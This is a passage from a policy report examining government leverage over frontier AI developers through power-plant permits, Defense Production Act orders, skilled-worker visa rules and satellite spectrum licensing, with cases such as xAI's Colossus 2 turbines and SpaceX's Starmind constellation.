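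xAI built the power plant for its second data centre, Colossus 2, across the state line in Southaven. The NAACP says in its complaint that the company installed turbines there between 1 August and 18 December 2025. The Vanguard USA's *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive* reports that the site had at least 27 turbines by April 2026, with a combined capacity of at least 495 megawatts. If xAI installed all 27 during those 20 weeks, it added one about every five days. Together, the turbines could power about 330,000 H200-type accelerators drawing 1.5 kilowatts each.

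The 20 weeks exclude the time xAI spent finding the turbines, so they aren't directly comparable with a five-year delivery time. Still, a developer willing to use many small machines can have power years before a buyer who has just ordered a large one. xAI also kept adding to the site. Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution* counts 59 turbines at Colossus 2 in July 2026.

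#### When a turbine on a trailer needs a permit

American air law requires a permit to build a large stationary source of pollution. It regulates vehicles and other mobile sources mainly through standards for their manufacturers. xAI's turbines stood on flatbed trailers, and in July 2025 Mississippi's environmental regulator wrote that it understood they would be "mobile" and "temporary". On that reading, xAI could install them without first getting a permit.

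The NAACP sued in April 2026. The US Justice Department asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that Colossus 2 supports national security operations, but the court refused. On 30 October Judge Debra Brown also rejected xAI's request to dismiss and held that the turbines were not mobile sources under Mississippi's rules. She had not yet decided whether to grant a preliminary injunction, which could restrict the turbines before a trial. The pollution figures in the case, including an estimate of 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year from the first 27 turbines, are still allegations.

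The regulator had meanwhile given xAI a permit for 41 permanent turbines on 10 March. Such permits usually follow years of consultation, according to the Greek news site Insider, drawing on CNBC's reporting. Environmental groups asked the state to revoke the permit. They said government emails showed that the agency had hurried under pressure from the company, and that xAI did not have to use the cleanest turbines available. In August xAI said it would replace its unpermitted turbines with a larger permitted plant. If it removes the unpermitted ones by July 2027, as it agreed with the regulator, some will have been there for almost two years.

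The permit requirement could have delayed Colossus 2 by many months if Mississippi had applied it from the start. The state wanted the project and chose to interpret the law in a way that allowed it, so a private organisation brought the challenge. A lawsuit takes longer to have an effect than a regulator's refusal. Judge Brown ruled 15 months after the first turbines arrived, by which time xAI had more than doubled their number. The ruling may matter more to the next developer in Mississippi, who can no longer safely assume that turbines mounted on trailers don't need a permit.

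### Who could decide which orders come first

Several public authorities could influence who gets generating equipment or who may run it. The table gives the position in early December 2026.

| Power | Who holds it | Use so far |
|---|---|---|
| Priority and allocation orders | US federal departments | No public case of ranking orders by AI developer |
| Purchases, loans and guarantees | US Energy Department | Support for grid projects and energy supply |
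| Limits on foreign grid equipment | US Energy Department | Detailed rules due on 24 December |
| Air permits | State and local agencies | Dispute in Mississippi; temporary pause in Texas |
| Export licences | Governments of the makers' countries | No public case aimed at AI developers |

The strongest power over the turbine queue comes from the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the US government direct private production for national defence. The government can give an order a priority rating, and the manufacturer must then generally fill it before unrated orders. It can also issue allocation orders, which can control how a supplier distributes what it makes. In December 2026 the Interior Department set out procedures for using both kinds of order in the energy sector. Companies must accept rated orders with some exceptions, and wilful violations are a crime, according to Headwaters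 Wire's *Interior issues interim rule setting Defense Production Act energy priority procedures* (2026). Turbine orders might instead go through the Commerce Department's parallel system for industrial goods.

Washington could use a priority order to move a utility ahead of an AI developer in the queue for turbines, or the reverse. The Justice Department's defence of Colossus 2 suggests that the current administration would be more likely to favour AI developers. It could in theory offer priority only to developers that accepted safety testing. Early delivery would be a valuable reward for a developer facing a five-year wait, and the government would not have to ban anyone from building. But the government would have to justify the order on national defence grounds, and the offer would matter little to a developer that already had enough small turbines.

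The administration has so far used the Defense Production Act mainly to increase supply. A presidential memorandum of April 2026 authorises purchases and financial support for transformers and other grid equipment (Federal Register, *Presidential Determination Pursuant to Section 303 of the Defense Production Act*, 2026). It was one of five that month, and eligible projects could include turbine factories, according to The Straits Times' *Trump invokes wartime powers to fund new energy projects* (2026). Mondaq's *defense production act determinations could reshape domestic energy and infrastructure strategy* notes that these decisions do not directly require companies to do anything. In October the Energy Department announced plans to fund more transmission capacity in Virginia and West Virginia (*Energy Department Announces Virginia and West Virginia Transmission Project*, 2026).

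An order on foreign equipment comes closer to conditional access. President Trump signed *Declaring a National Emergency to Secure the United States Bulk-Power System* (White House, 2026) on 26 August. It lets the Energy Department block purchases of foreign-made grid equipment, or allow them on conditions, if the equipment has links to a listed country or company and poses a security risk. The order can cover turbines, transformers and batteries. The department can also order the removal of equipment installed after 26 August, according to National Law Review's *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order Regarding Bulk Power System Equipment*.

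The conditions must deal with risks such as sabotage, remote access and interrupted supply, which leaves little room for terms on how a developer trains its models. It is also unclear how far the order applies to equipment at a site that never connects to the grid. Its most likely effect on AI developers is to make batteries and some transformers harder to buy, especially if cautious lenders reject any supplier the department might later list.

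Germany or Japan could restrict turbine exports, but neither could target American AI developers without harming a major manufacturer of its own. GE Vernova's American production would continue, and many of the delayed customers would be utilities. The United States could likewise block GE Vernova's exports to a data centre abroad, but Siemens Energy or Mitsubishi Power might take the order unless their governments also blocked it.

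### Engines, fuel cells and other ways around the wait

Instead of buying a new large turbine, developers can buy engines, rent small turbines or look for used ones. They can also use fuel cells, which make electricity from gas through a chemical reaction instead of burning it, greatly reducing nitrogen oxide emissions. Batteries help a site get more from its generators, but they only store power, so they can't run a campus alone. The National Center for Energy Analytics' *The Rise of AI* forecasts that gas turbines and engines of various kinds will dominate new supply for large AI sites over the next two to five years.

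These alternatives also have limits. Orders for turbines below 20 megawatts reached a record in 2025, and data centres now compete with utilities for machines of 30 to 100 megawatts, according to AllMind AI's *Cracking the Power Supply Chain Code*, a summary of a trade article. Smaller machines usually burn more fuel for the same electricity. Engines may also have higher emissions, so a developer that uses them to avoid the turbine queue may find it harder to get an air permit.

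The price of gas turbines is unlikely to stop a frontier developer from using them. Suppose a gigawatt of on-site generation costs roughly 3 billion dollars. The site could run about 670,000 H200-type accelerators, which would cost 20 billion dollars at 30,000 dollars each. Doubling the price of the power plant would raise the combined bill from 23 to 26 billion dollars, or 13 percent. A developer would probably pay that to avoid leaving its chips idle for a year. Smaller companies and ordinary electricity customers cannot outbid it as easily, so the shortage may slow them more than the leading AI companies.

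This kind of shortage gives governments little direct leverage, but it strengthens their other powers. A developer that loses a grid connection can't order a large turbine and start work the next year. If the state also controls the air permit, it can block most of the machines that are available sooner. Texas briefly held back both connections and permits in autumn 2026, at least officially. A longer pause would have forced developers without existing permits to use low-emission power, such as fuel cells, or move to another state.

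## Visas for AI researchers and engineers

An AI researcher takes about five years or more to train. Many of the people who build frontier AI in the United States came from other countries and needed the US government's permission to study or work there. The government is not publicly known to have used that permission to set terms for how a developer trains or tests its models. Its strongest recent attempt to restrict skilled visas, a $100,000 fee announced in September 2025, targeted outsourcing companies. Frontier laboratories could pay the fee or avoid it, and by October 2026 two federal courts had ruled against collecting it.

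### Where the researchers come from

The most widely used figures come from the *Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2024) by MacroPolo, a think tank that belonged to the Paulson Institute. MacroPolo traced the careers of researchers who had papers accepted in 2022 at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Of those working at American institutions, 37 percent had earned their first degree in the United States, 38 percent in China and a quarter elsewhere. Among roughly the top 2 percent of researchers in the field, 57 percent worked in the United States, down from 65 percent three years earlier. *The Weakest Link*, a comparison of American and Chinese inputs to AI by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), uses the same data.

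These figures are now four years old. They classify people by the country of their first degree, so someone who left China at 17 to study in California counts as American. They also cover conference authors, so they may underrepresent frontier laboratories, which publish less than they used to. Evidence from inside the laboratories is thinner but consistent with the figures. The New York Times reported that when Meta announced its superintelligence laboratory in mid-2025, all 11 of the new researchers it named were immigrants, and seven came from China.

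Most AI researchers who move to the United States seem to stay. In 2025 the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace looked up 100 leading Chinese AI researchers who had worked at American institutions in 2019 and found that 87 still did.

### Routes into an American laboratory

A typical foreign researcher arrives as a doctoral student, works for a while on a work permit for graduates, moves to a work visa and eventually becomes a permanent resident. The table lists the main routes.

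| Route | Who uses it | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Optional Practical Training (OPT) | Graduates of American universities on student visas | One year of work, plus two in science and engineering |
| H-1B | People hired for jobs that need a specialised degree | 85,000 new visas a year for companies, no cap for universities; usually six years at most |
| O-1 | People with an outstanding record | No cap, but the evidence must be strong |
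| L-1 | Staff who transfer from a company's foreign office | At least a year's work for the company abroad |
| Permanent residence (green card) | People who settle | Limits per country, with waits of many years for Indians in particular |

An O-1 applicant needs a major international award or at least three of eight kinds of evidence, such as influential publications, judging other people's work or high pay. A well-known AI researcher can often meet this standard, but an excellent engineer who has never published may not.

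Work visas expire, so the government decides on most of these researchers and engineers more than once. Each decision lets it set new terms, which it cannot do with a chip it has already allowed a company to sell. These chances largely end when the person becomes a permanent resident.

### What the $100,000 fee covered

President Trump signed the proclamation, *Restriction on Entry of Certain Nonimmigrant Workers* (White House, 2025), on 19 September 2025, and the fee took effect two days later for an initial 12 months. In the proclamation, he accused employers of using the H-1B to replace Americans with cheaper foreign workers. He singled out IT outsourcing companies and did not mention AI. An H-1B petition previously cost an employer between $2,000 and $5,000, according to Higher Ed Dive.

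Employers owed the $100,000 fee on new H-1B petitions for people outside the United States. They did not owe it for someone already in the country who moved from a student visa to an H-1B, extended a visa or changed employer. Boston University's *USCIS Publishes Additional Guidance Regarding $100,000 H-1B Fee* (2025) summarises these rules, which come from US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS), the agency that decides the petitions. The State Department's *Restriction on Entry of Certain Nonimmigrant Workers* (2025) says the government revoked no existing visas. Universities had no general exemption from the fee, although the annual cap on H-1B visas does not apply to them.

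Few employers paid the $100,000 H-1B fee; USCIS had received only 85 payments, worth $8.5 million, by mid-February 2026. (Best Law Firms' *Court Blocks $100K H-1B Fee* describes the 85 as employers rather than payments.) The count exaggerates how far demand fell, because it covers just under five months and misses the spring, when companies file most of their capped petitions. Still, the low number suggests that most employers who would have owed the fee hired someone else, used another route or waited for the courts.

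### Conflicting rulings

The government won the first case over the $100,000 H-1B visa fee in December 2025, when a federal judge in Washington, D.C., ruled against the US Chamber of Commerce and the Association of American Universities. The groups had argued that the fee went beyond what the law allows, as Snavely (2026) recounts in *Federal court upholds $100,000 H-1B visa fee pending appeal*. The judge found that the fee was within the president's authority over the entry of foreigners.

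On 8 June 2026 Judge Leo Sorokin in Massachusetts reached the opposite conclusion in a case brought by 20 states, and struck the fee down entirely. He held that it was a tax, whatever the government called it, and that Congress had not authorised the president to levy one. According to Watson Immigration Law (2026), the government had acknowledged that the fee was not meant to cover the cost of handling petitions. Sorokin also found that the agencies had skipped the public consultation that federal law requires before they issue a binding rule.

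The government asked the First Circuit, the regional appeals court, to suspend his ruling. The court refused on 24 July because the government had not shown that it was likely to win, according to National Law Review's *$100,000 H-1B Fee on Hold While Government’s Appeal Proceeds* (2026). USCIS agreed to stop collecting the fee but said it still planned to collect payment if a court lifted the order, as the American Immigration Lawyers Association's *Federal Court Cases* reports.

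On 18 September, Trump extended the fee to 21 September 2027. On 30 September, Judge Haywood Gilliam in California blocked enforcement under both the original proclamation and the extension. He found that the agencies had not considered alternatives or the employers who relied on the existing system, Mint reports. He declined to certify a class of affected employers, partly because his order already applied broadly, according to the Justice Action Center, which speaks for the plaintiffs' side.

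The government appealed again on 9 October, according to Financial Express' *$100K H-1B visa fee battle escalates as Trump administration fights court rejection*. Later that month, USCIS began approving some petitions without the fee. Hindustan Times' *US starts approving H-1B petitions without Trump’s $100,000 fee* attributes this to an immigration law firm that had been preparing to sue over the delays. Some petitions were still stuck in mid-November, according to NDTV Profit's *More H-1B Visa Curbs*. The fee's long-term status remained uncertain, and the Supreme Court may have to settle it.

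Judges in Massachusetts and Washington accepted that the president has broad power over who enters the country, but they disagreed about whether he may charge for entry. As the law stood in late 2026, a president who wanted leverage over skilled workers had a stronger legal basis for refusing them entry than for charging for it.

### Frontier laboratories, universities and start-ups

A $100,000 fee spread over a three-year visa comes to about $33,000 a year. That adds 7 percent to what an employer pays for a researcher earning $500,000, 22 percent for a start-up engineer earning $150,000, and 51 percent for a university researcher earning $65,000. These salaries are illustrative, and pay at the top can be much higher. ARI mentions alleged bonuses of up to $100 million, a thousand times the fee, for the most sought-after AI researchers.

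Frontier laboratories could also avoid the fee by hiring foreign graduates already in the United States, using O-1 visas for well-known researchers, or employing people at an office abroad. There is no public evidence that the fee delayed a frontier model.

Universities had fewer choices because they recruit many researchers from other countries. An immigration lawyer told Higher Ed Dive that small colleges could not afford the fee and that large ones did not want to spend so much. Stanford, the University of Michigan and the University of Florida each received more than 100 H-1B approvals in fiscal 2026. Some states went further than the federal government. Florida's public universities stopped hiring new H-1B staff until January 2027, and Governor Abbott ordered a similar pause in Texas until May 2027. If these measures last, they could eventually harm AI laboratories by weakening the university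 departments that train their recruits.

In *Give Me Your Tired, Your Poor, Your High-Skilled Labor* (2022), Dimmock, Huang and Weisbenner compared start-ups that had good and bad luck in the H-1B lottery. The lucky ones were more likely to raise further funding and eventually to go public or be acquired. Start-ups also have little money and usually no foreign office, and a restriction on skilled visas may therefore protect the leading AI companies from new competitors.

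The new lottery has a similar bias. Since February 2026 the government has given each registration one to four entries, depending on how the salary compares with others in the same occupation and area (Chadha, 2026, *A US job is no longer enough*). A frontier laboratory can offer even a new graduate enough to qualify for four entries. A start-up that pays partly in shares generally cannot count them as salary. The Labor Department has also proposed higher minimum salaries for foreign workers. The lowest level would rise from the 17th to the 34th percentile of local pay for the occupation, and the highest from the 67th to the 88th (Hindustan Times, *H-1B, green card applicants may face potential wage hikes as rule advances*). The White House budget office was reviewing the final rule in November.

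#### A second six-figure fee

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has meanwhile proposed a different charge in *Fee for Certain H-1B Petitions* (2026). The comparison below also draws on the National Law Review's *DHS Proposes $103,265 Fee for Cap-Subject H-1B Petitions*.

| | Fee of September 2025 | Fee proposed in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | $100,000 | $103,265 |
| Petitions covered | New ones for workers outside the United States | New ones under the annual cap |
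| Graduates already in the country | Exempt if they change status there | Covered if their employer falls under the cap |
| Universities and non-profit research bodies | Covered | Largely exempt |
| Claimed legal basis | President's power over entry | DHS's power to set fees |
| Position in November 2026 | Two courts have ruled against it; appeals continue | Not in force |

The proposed fee would apply to graduates of American universities, the main group that frontier laboratories hire from, but would exempt the universities themselves. DHS expects it to raise 8.8 billion dollars a year, which is the fee multiplied by all 85,000 places under the cap. This estimate assumes that no employer drops out, which is hard to believe given the experience with the first fee.

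Two other proposals concern students. Mirza (2026) reports in *US proposes upping H-1B visa fee to more than $100,000* that a separate plan could charge up to $100,000 for OPT, the work permission that graduates use first. The government had not released the plan, so this is weak evidence. A finished rule would have limited most students to four years before they needed an extension, although a doctorate in computer science often takes longer. A court blocked the rule on 14 September 2026, the day before it was due to take effect, according to Pabian Law (2026).

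### Where the work goes after a refusal

*How Do Restrictions on High-Skilled Immigration Affect Offshoring?* (2024), by the economist Britta Glennon, provides the best-known estimate of what companies do when they cannot get visas. Glennon combined H-1B records with confidential government surveys of American multinationals. She compared companies that visa limits affected to different degrees. The H-1B cap fell from 195,000 to 65,000 in fiscal 2004, which hurt companies that relied heavily on H-1B workers more than others. In 2007 and 2008 the government chose petitions by lottery, so some companies lost more workers than others by chance.

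Glennon found that for every 100 visas multinationals failed to get, they hired about 40 extra people abroad on average. The most international companies hired about 90 extra. These jobs went mainly to Canada, India and China.

Her sample consists of established multinationals with all kinds of skilled staff, in a period before large language models. Frontier laboratories resemble the most international of these companies in that several already have research offices in cities such as London and Zurich. A researcher there can run experiments on accelerators in Texas. But a small team on one training run may work much less effectively if its members are in different time zones, and her estimates do not measure that.

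Workers who are refused visas may matter less to companies than employers claim. Doran, Gelber and Isen (2022), in *The Effects of High-Skilled Immigration Policy on Firms*, used tax records to compare companies that won and lost earlier H-1B lotteries. Companies that won an extra visa did not have noticeably more employees or patents afterward, because the new worker largely replaced someone else. This conflicts with the results for start-ups, though perhaps only because the companies differ. A large company can replace an ordinary programmer fairly easily, but it would have more trouble replacing one of the few people who have managed a very large training run, since much of what they know about why such runs fail has never been written down.

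Other countries can benefit quickly. In July 2023 Canada offered 10,000 work permits to holders of American H-1B visas, and applicants filled every place within two days. Not all of them necessarily moved, but the response showed that many skilled workers wanted an alternative.

If the United States wants to slow China, refusing Chinese researchers is likely to be counterproductive, because the United States gains their work while they stay and China loses it. Some may take American know-how home, but the Carnegie figures show that few of the leading researchers had left. This supports ARI's recommendation to vet Chinese scientists case by case instead of holding up whole groups. Refusing a researcher would stop that person from learning a laboratory's methods, but the benefit is limited because China can train its own researchers. Zegart and Johnston (2025), in a Hoover Institution study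 of more than 200 DeepSeek authors, found that over half had never studied or worked outside China.

### Recruitment abroad and limits on leaving China

Several governments have tried to attract researchers whom American policy discourages. The European Union announced 500 million euros for 2025 to 2027, and Britain set up a fund of 54 million pounds. Canada budgeted about 1.7 billion Canadian dollars to recruit more than 1,000 researchers. In October 2025 China introduced the K visa for young people in science and technology, who do not need a Chinese employer to sponsor them. The official announcements of these schemes and their budgets contain little information about how many AI researchers have moved because of them.

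China's recruitment of individual scientists is harder to document. ARI says that China's programmes recruit hundreds of top researchers a year, with packages that include housing and signing bonuses above $400,000. A 2023 Reuters investigation found similar bonuses, but ARI is a secondary source and is arguing for a position. A bonus of that size would not by itself draw a leading researcher away from an American laboratory. Family, language and the chance to lead a group probably matter more.

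Reports that China restricts foreign travel by people who work in AI rest on unnamed sources. In early 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. The Information reported that some DeepSeek employees had handed over their passports. The Chinese government has published no such rule, so it is unclear how many people the restrictions cover or what happens to someone who ignores them. Such restrictions could stop know-how from leaving China more reliably than American visa rules could stop it from reaching China. They might also discourage Chinese researchers abroad from returning.

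The United States restricts some of its own people too. Under the October 2022 chip rules, American citizens and permanent residents need a licence to support advanced chipmaking in China. Within days, ASML told its American staff to stop serving customers there. The rule worked far faster than a visa restriction would because the engineers were already doing the work and the law applied to them personally. The same approach would have little effect on Chinese AI developers, few of whom seem to depend on American staff.

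### Visa terms for AI developers

The H-1B programme is a blunt way to influence frontier AI because it covers so many other workers. In fiscal 2024 the US government approved petitions for 399,378 workers across all eligible occupations, 71 percent of them from India, according to Outlook India's *Trump’s $103,265 H-1B Fee Proposal*. Even if 4,000 of the 399,378 worked on frontier AI, a general restriction would affect about 99 other workers for each one it was meant to reach.

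The government can, however, act against a single employer. The proclamation lets the secretary of homeland security exempt a person, a company or an industry in the national interest. In autumn 2026 the Labor Department suspended eight companies, including Microsoft, from the certification that many foreign workers need for permanent residence. It cited a federal investigation of the companies, which were among the biggest H-1B sponsors. Amazon and Meta, also large sponsors, were not suspended. The suspension was unrelated to AI safety, but the department showed that it could stop new and pending applications from one large AI developer while its competitors' applications continued.

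DHS could in principle exempt developers from a visa fee if they reported their largest training runs or accepted outside testing. A laboratory that hired 200 people a year from abroad would save $20 million a year. That is a small sum for a company that spends billions on chips, so a developer that objected to the terms could pay the fee instead.

Threatening to refuse all of a developer's visa applications would be stronger, but refusals would take effect slowly. Suppose a developer has 1,000 researchers and hires 200 a year, 120 of them foreign. If the government refused all 120, the developer would have 1,080 researchers after a year instead of the planned 1,200, or 10 percent fewer, even if it found no replacements. Refusing renewals as well would hurt the developer sooner, but it would also send experienced people to other countries, possibly to the developer's foreign offices.

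A condition on AI conduct would not be a tax, so it would avoid Sorokin's main objection. The agencies would still have to consult the public properly and explain why a worker's entry becomes harmful when the employer has skipped a safety test. A court might find that link too weak, but Congress could remove the doubt by writing the condition into law.

Export law offers a narrower tool. When an American company shows controlled technology to a foreign employee in the United States, the law generally treats this as an export to the employee's home country, unless the employee is a permanent resident. The company may then need a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which can attach conditions to it, such as limits on what the employee may see. If BIS put certain frontier training methods on its control list, it could set terms for the most sensitive work without affecting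 other visa holders. Those methods would be hard to define precisely, and the rule would not cover published research.

Visa rules also affect how freely researchers can object to what their employer does. An H-1B worker who loses a job generally has up to 60 days to find a new sponsor, change status or leave the country, which may discourage foreign staff from resigning or reporting a safety problem. Giving people who report dangerous practices more time would increase their influence over developers without requiring the government to refuse anyone a visa.

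### When AI does some of the research

All of this assumes that frontier laboratories will go on needing large numbers of skilled people. ARI notes that some companies say AI has reduced the staff they need for a given amount of software work. The laboratories have since made larger claims. In a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that its model Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 percent in February. If that meant 26 percent of the labour, with no human time spent on it, the same staff could do

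1 ÷ (1 − 0.26) ≈ 1.35

times as much work. The real gain is probably smaller because people still supervise what Claude leads. Anthropic also used its own models to produce the ratings.

OpenAI made a comparable claim in *Research acceleration* (2026), saying it had reached its goal of an automated research intern, which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the research priorities. Help Net Security reports that more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours needed human intervention.

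An outside test found a similar division of labour. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) gave AI agents the questions behind two unpublished conference papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had written the papers rejected both results. Two cases are too few to show how often this happens, and the models have improved since, but the test suggests that AI is taking over engineering sooner than judging which results to believe.

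If that continues, laboratories will need fewer new engineers, and the H-1B lottery will matter less to them. The researchers who choose the questions and check the answers may become more valuable. They are also the most likely to qualify for an O-1, and laboratories would most readily pay a six-figure fee or open an office abroad for them. ARI considers another possibility, that companies will keep their junior engineers and get more done. In either case, more of the research would depend on computing power, which a government can count and withhold more easily than it can control where people choose to work.

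## Satellite and spectrum licences for data centres in orbit

Some of that computing power may eventually move into orbit. SpaceX, which owns xAI, wants to launch up to a million solar-powered data centres, which would need no grid connection or local vote but do need licences from the American government. On 25 November 2026 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates non-government radio use in the United States, approved most of the plan, called Starmind. The FCC's conditions cover radio interference, debris and deadlines, and don't restrict what SpaceX runs on the computers. No frontier model yet depends on a computer in orbit, so even a refusal would have had little effect on AI developers.

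### Who allocates frequencies and orbits

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bars states from owning orbits. Governments share out radio frequencies, however, because two satellites that transmit on the same frequency in the same part of the sky can interfere with each other. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, keeps the register of which satellites use which frequencies from which orbits. A company cannot apply to the ITU directly, so a national government files for it. The operator whose government files first generally has priority, and later operators must avoid interfering with it.

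A filing costs little compared with a constellation, so governments have reserved frequencies for many satellites that nobody built. In 2019 the ITU's members adopted deadlines for large constellations in the main satellite bands. An operator must have a satellite working within seven years of the filing, 10 percent of the constellation within nine, half within twelve and all of it within fourteen. One that falls behind loses part of its planned constellation, in proportion to the shortfall.

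A national government can fine an operator or switch off a satellite, but the ITU cannot. The Outer Space Treaty requires each government to authorise and supervise what its companies do in space. In the United States, the FCC licenses the radio equipment and reviews debris plans, while the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) licenses launches. According to Breaking Defense (2026), the FCC has no authority over the Defense Department's own satellites, but companies that sell satellite services to the military need an FCC licence.

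Each country also decides whether foreign satellites may communicate with antennas on its territory, a permission known as market access. This gives governments some leverage over satellite internet, because every customer needs an antenna. An orbital data centre is harder to exclude, since it can send its results to an antenna in a friendly country and from there over the ordinary internet.

### Why laser links need no spectrum

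Starmind would exchange data mainly by laser, and international radio rules do not cover lasers. The rules define radio waves as those with frequencies below 3,000 gigahertz (GHz). Satellite lasers commonly use infrared light with a wavelength of 1.55 micrometres, which has a frequency of

300,000,000 m/s ÷ 0.00000155 m ≈ 194,000 GHz,

about 65 times the limit.

There is also little need to share out laser frequencies, because the beams are narrow. A beam's width is roughly the distance it has travelled times its wavelength, divided by the width of the transmitter. After 1,000 kilometres, a laser beam from a 10-centimetre telescope is about 15 metres wide. At that distance, a 19 GHz radio beam from a half-metre dish is about 32 kilometres wide, so it can easily reach someone else's receiver.

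A February notice from the FCC describes laser links among the Starmind satellites and from them to Starlink, SpaceX's existing internet constellation, which would send the traffic on to authorised ground stations by radio. Starlink already has the licences for those radio links, so Starmind needed very little new spectrum.

SpaceX has had less success with the FCC where it can't use lasers instead of radio. In April 2026 the FCC refused to let SpaceX and other companies use certain bands that rivals already held. According to Teslarati, SpaceX wanted spectrum for satellites that connect directly to ordinary phones, which need radio. Spectrum licensing therefore gives regulators much more leverage over that business than over computing in orbit.

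A satellite with no radio might not need an FCC licence. The FAA would still review it before an American launch, because the FAA checks payloads that no other agency regulates. But SpaceX wants radio as a backup for Starmind, since an operator that loses its only laser link can no longer steer the satellite away from a collision. The FCC's authority over Starmind therefore depends on a backup radio that SpaceX hopes to use rarely.

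### What the FCC approved

The order, DA 26-1273, lets SpaceX use two Ka-band frequency ranges, 18.8–19.3 GHz from satellite to ground and 28.6–29.1 GHz from ground to satellite. SpaceX may use them only to track and control the satellites in backup and emergency situations. TechRadar's *FCC clears SpaceX's 1-million-satellite Starmind constellation* points out that this is much narrower than permission to run a million data centres.

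SpaceX cannot demand protection from other operators' signals, and it must stop transmitting if someone shows it is causing interference. It has to coordinate with federal agencies before using the lower band, and it needs a separate licence for any ground station that Starmind contacts directly. Twice a year it must report how many satellites it has launched, how many have failed or fallen back into the atmosphere, and how many close approaches there were. These details come from Báo Mới's *Mỹ cấp phép SpaceX Starmind triển khai một triệu trung tâm* (2026), a Vietnamese summary of the order.

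The satellites would orbit between 500 and 1,002 kilometres up. A dead satellite near the bottom of that range falls within years because of air resistance, but one near the top can stay up for centuries. FCC rules require operators to bring satellites down within five years of the end of their mission. SpaceX asked for the option to move those above 600 kilometres into a disposal orbit around the Earth or the Sun instead. The FCC postponed that decision because the company had not shown that the alternatives were safe. SpaceX may not launch any Starmind satellite to an orbit above 600 kilometres until it has applied for a modified licence with a complete debris plan. In January, the FCC had approved 7,500 more Starlink satellites but deferred another 14,988, including those meant for orbits above 600 kilometres, according to KSL's *FCC approves SpaceX plan to deploy an additional 7,500 Starlink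 satellites*.

#### Deadlines from 2033 to 2040

SpaceX must have one satellite operating by 25 November 2033, 100,000 by the same date in 2035, 500,000 by 2038 and all one million by 2040. These deadlines come from rules the FCC adopted in July 2026, and the intervals between them match the ITU's. They are far looser than Starlink's, which require half of a constellation in about six years and the rest in nine. SpaceX had asked for no deadlines but withdrew that request in October. The FCC also excused it from posting a bond, which an operator forfeits if it does not build.

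Under the order, the licence lapses if SpaceX misses a deadline, but in practice the FCC has been more flexible. Amazon had until 30 July 2026 to launch half of its 3,232 internet satellites, and in June the FCC waived the deadline in return for a 20-month loss of spectrum priority, according to Space Daily's *The FCC just gave Amazon a pass on its Kuiper deadline* (2026). The same penalty would have almost no effect on Starmind, which has no spectrum priority to lose. If SpaceX were late, the FCC would have to cut back the licence, cancel it or accept the delay.

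### Objections from competitors and astronomers

Amazon, the satellite operator Viasat and the American Astronomical Society (AAS) asked the FCC in March to reject the application. Crisolago's *Amazon tried to kill Musk’s plan for 1 million AI satellites* reports that Amazon called the plan "an exercise in publicity and messaging" and calculated that launching a million satellites would take more than 220 years. Amazon argued that every other operator in low orbit would meanwhile have to plan around satellites that might never exist. The FCC's chairman, Brendan Carr, replied that Amazon should worry about its own launches, which were about 1,000 satellites behind schedule. In the order, the FCC treated the project's economics as outside its authority.

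Viasat feared the combined interference from a million satellites. The FCC answered that the whole laser network was very unlikely to fail and push every satellite onto the radio backup at once. It also said that its conditions on interference were sufficient.

The astronomers also objected that the satellites would reflect sunlight into optical telescopes and that heat from the computers would brighten the background for infrared ones. The FCC dismissed the objection about heat because it did not concern radio. For optical astronomy, it relied on SpaceX's promise to coordinate with the National Science Foundation. The AAS complained that the licence does not formally require this coordination, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's SpaceX Plan for 1 Million Satellites Could Waste Taxpayer Dollars* (2026). The AAS had already lost a similar case in July, when the FCC licensed a satellite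 for the start-up Reflect Orbital, which plans to sell reflected sunlight at night.

The Secure World Foundation, which works on the sustainable use of space, and DarkSky International objected to the process, arguing that so many exemptions together removed the legal safeguards for an untested technology. The FCC replied that it had often given such exemptions to new technologies and that no rule limits how many one applicant can have. It also refused to use a decision about a single company to cap the number of satellites in similar orbits.

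The objection most likely to reach a court is the lack of an environmental review. The FCC holds that the National Environmental Policy Act does not apply to activities in space, which is outside American territory, and that the FAA is responsible for the effects of launches. SpaceX had made much the same argument about the act in its *Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments* (2026). According to Conley's *Environmental Advocates, Astronomers Denounce FCC Approval* (2026), the legal group Earthjustice says the FCC ignored the law. A court that agreed with Earthjustice could delay Starmind, but a review of pollution and debris would not give anyone authority over AI training.

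### How much a gigawatt weighs

Each satellite would be 70 to 75 metres across, with solar panels that produce up to 250 kilowatts at their peak, according to New Atlas' *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation*. At that output, one gigawatt of power takes

1,000,000 kW ÷ 250 kW = 4,000 satellites.

At up to 4 tonnes each, 4,000 satellites would weigh up to 16,000 tonnes. Matching the estimated 618 megawatts of the six finished Stargate buildings in Abilene would take about 2,500 satellites, weighing up to 10,000 tonnes.

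SpaceX flew 165 missions in 2025, according to Teslarati. Its Falcon 9 rocket can carry roughly 17 tonnes to low orbit when the company recovers the booster, so a year of flights could lift about 2,800 tonnes. At that rate, launching one gigawatt of data centres would take nearly six years and leave no room for other customers.

The plan therefore depends on Starship, the much larger rocket that SpaceX is still testing. If Starship carries 100 tonnes per flight, launching a gigawatt of capacity would take 160 flights. In the latest test before the approval, the launch tower caught the returning ship, but its booster had exploded a day earlier, according to the L.A. Times' *SpaceX gets approval for 1 million data center satellites* (2026). The table shows what the licence deadlines imply, assuming 4 tonnes a satellite and 100 tonnes a flight.

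| Deadline (25 November) | Satellites | Peak power | Mass | Starship flights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2033 | 1 | 250 kilowatts | 4 tonnes | 1 |
| 2035 | 100,000 | 25 gigawatts | 400,000 tonnes | 4,000 |
| 2038 | 500,000 | 125 gigawatts | 2 million tonnes | 20,000 |
| 2040 | 1,000,000 | 250 gigawatts | 4 million tonnes | 40,000 |

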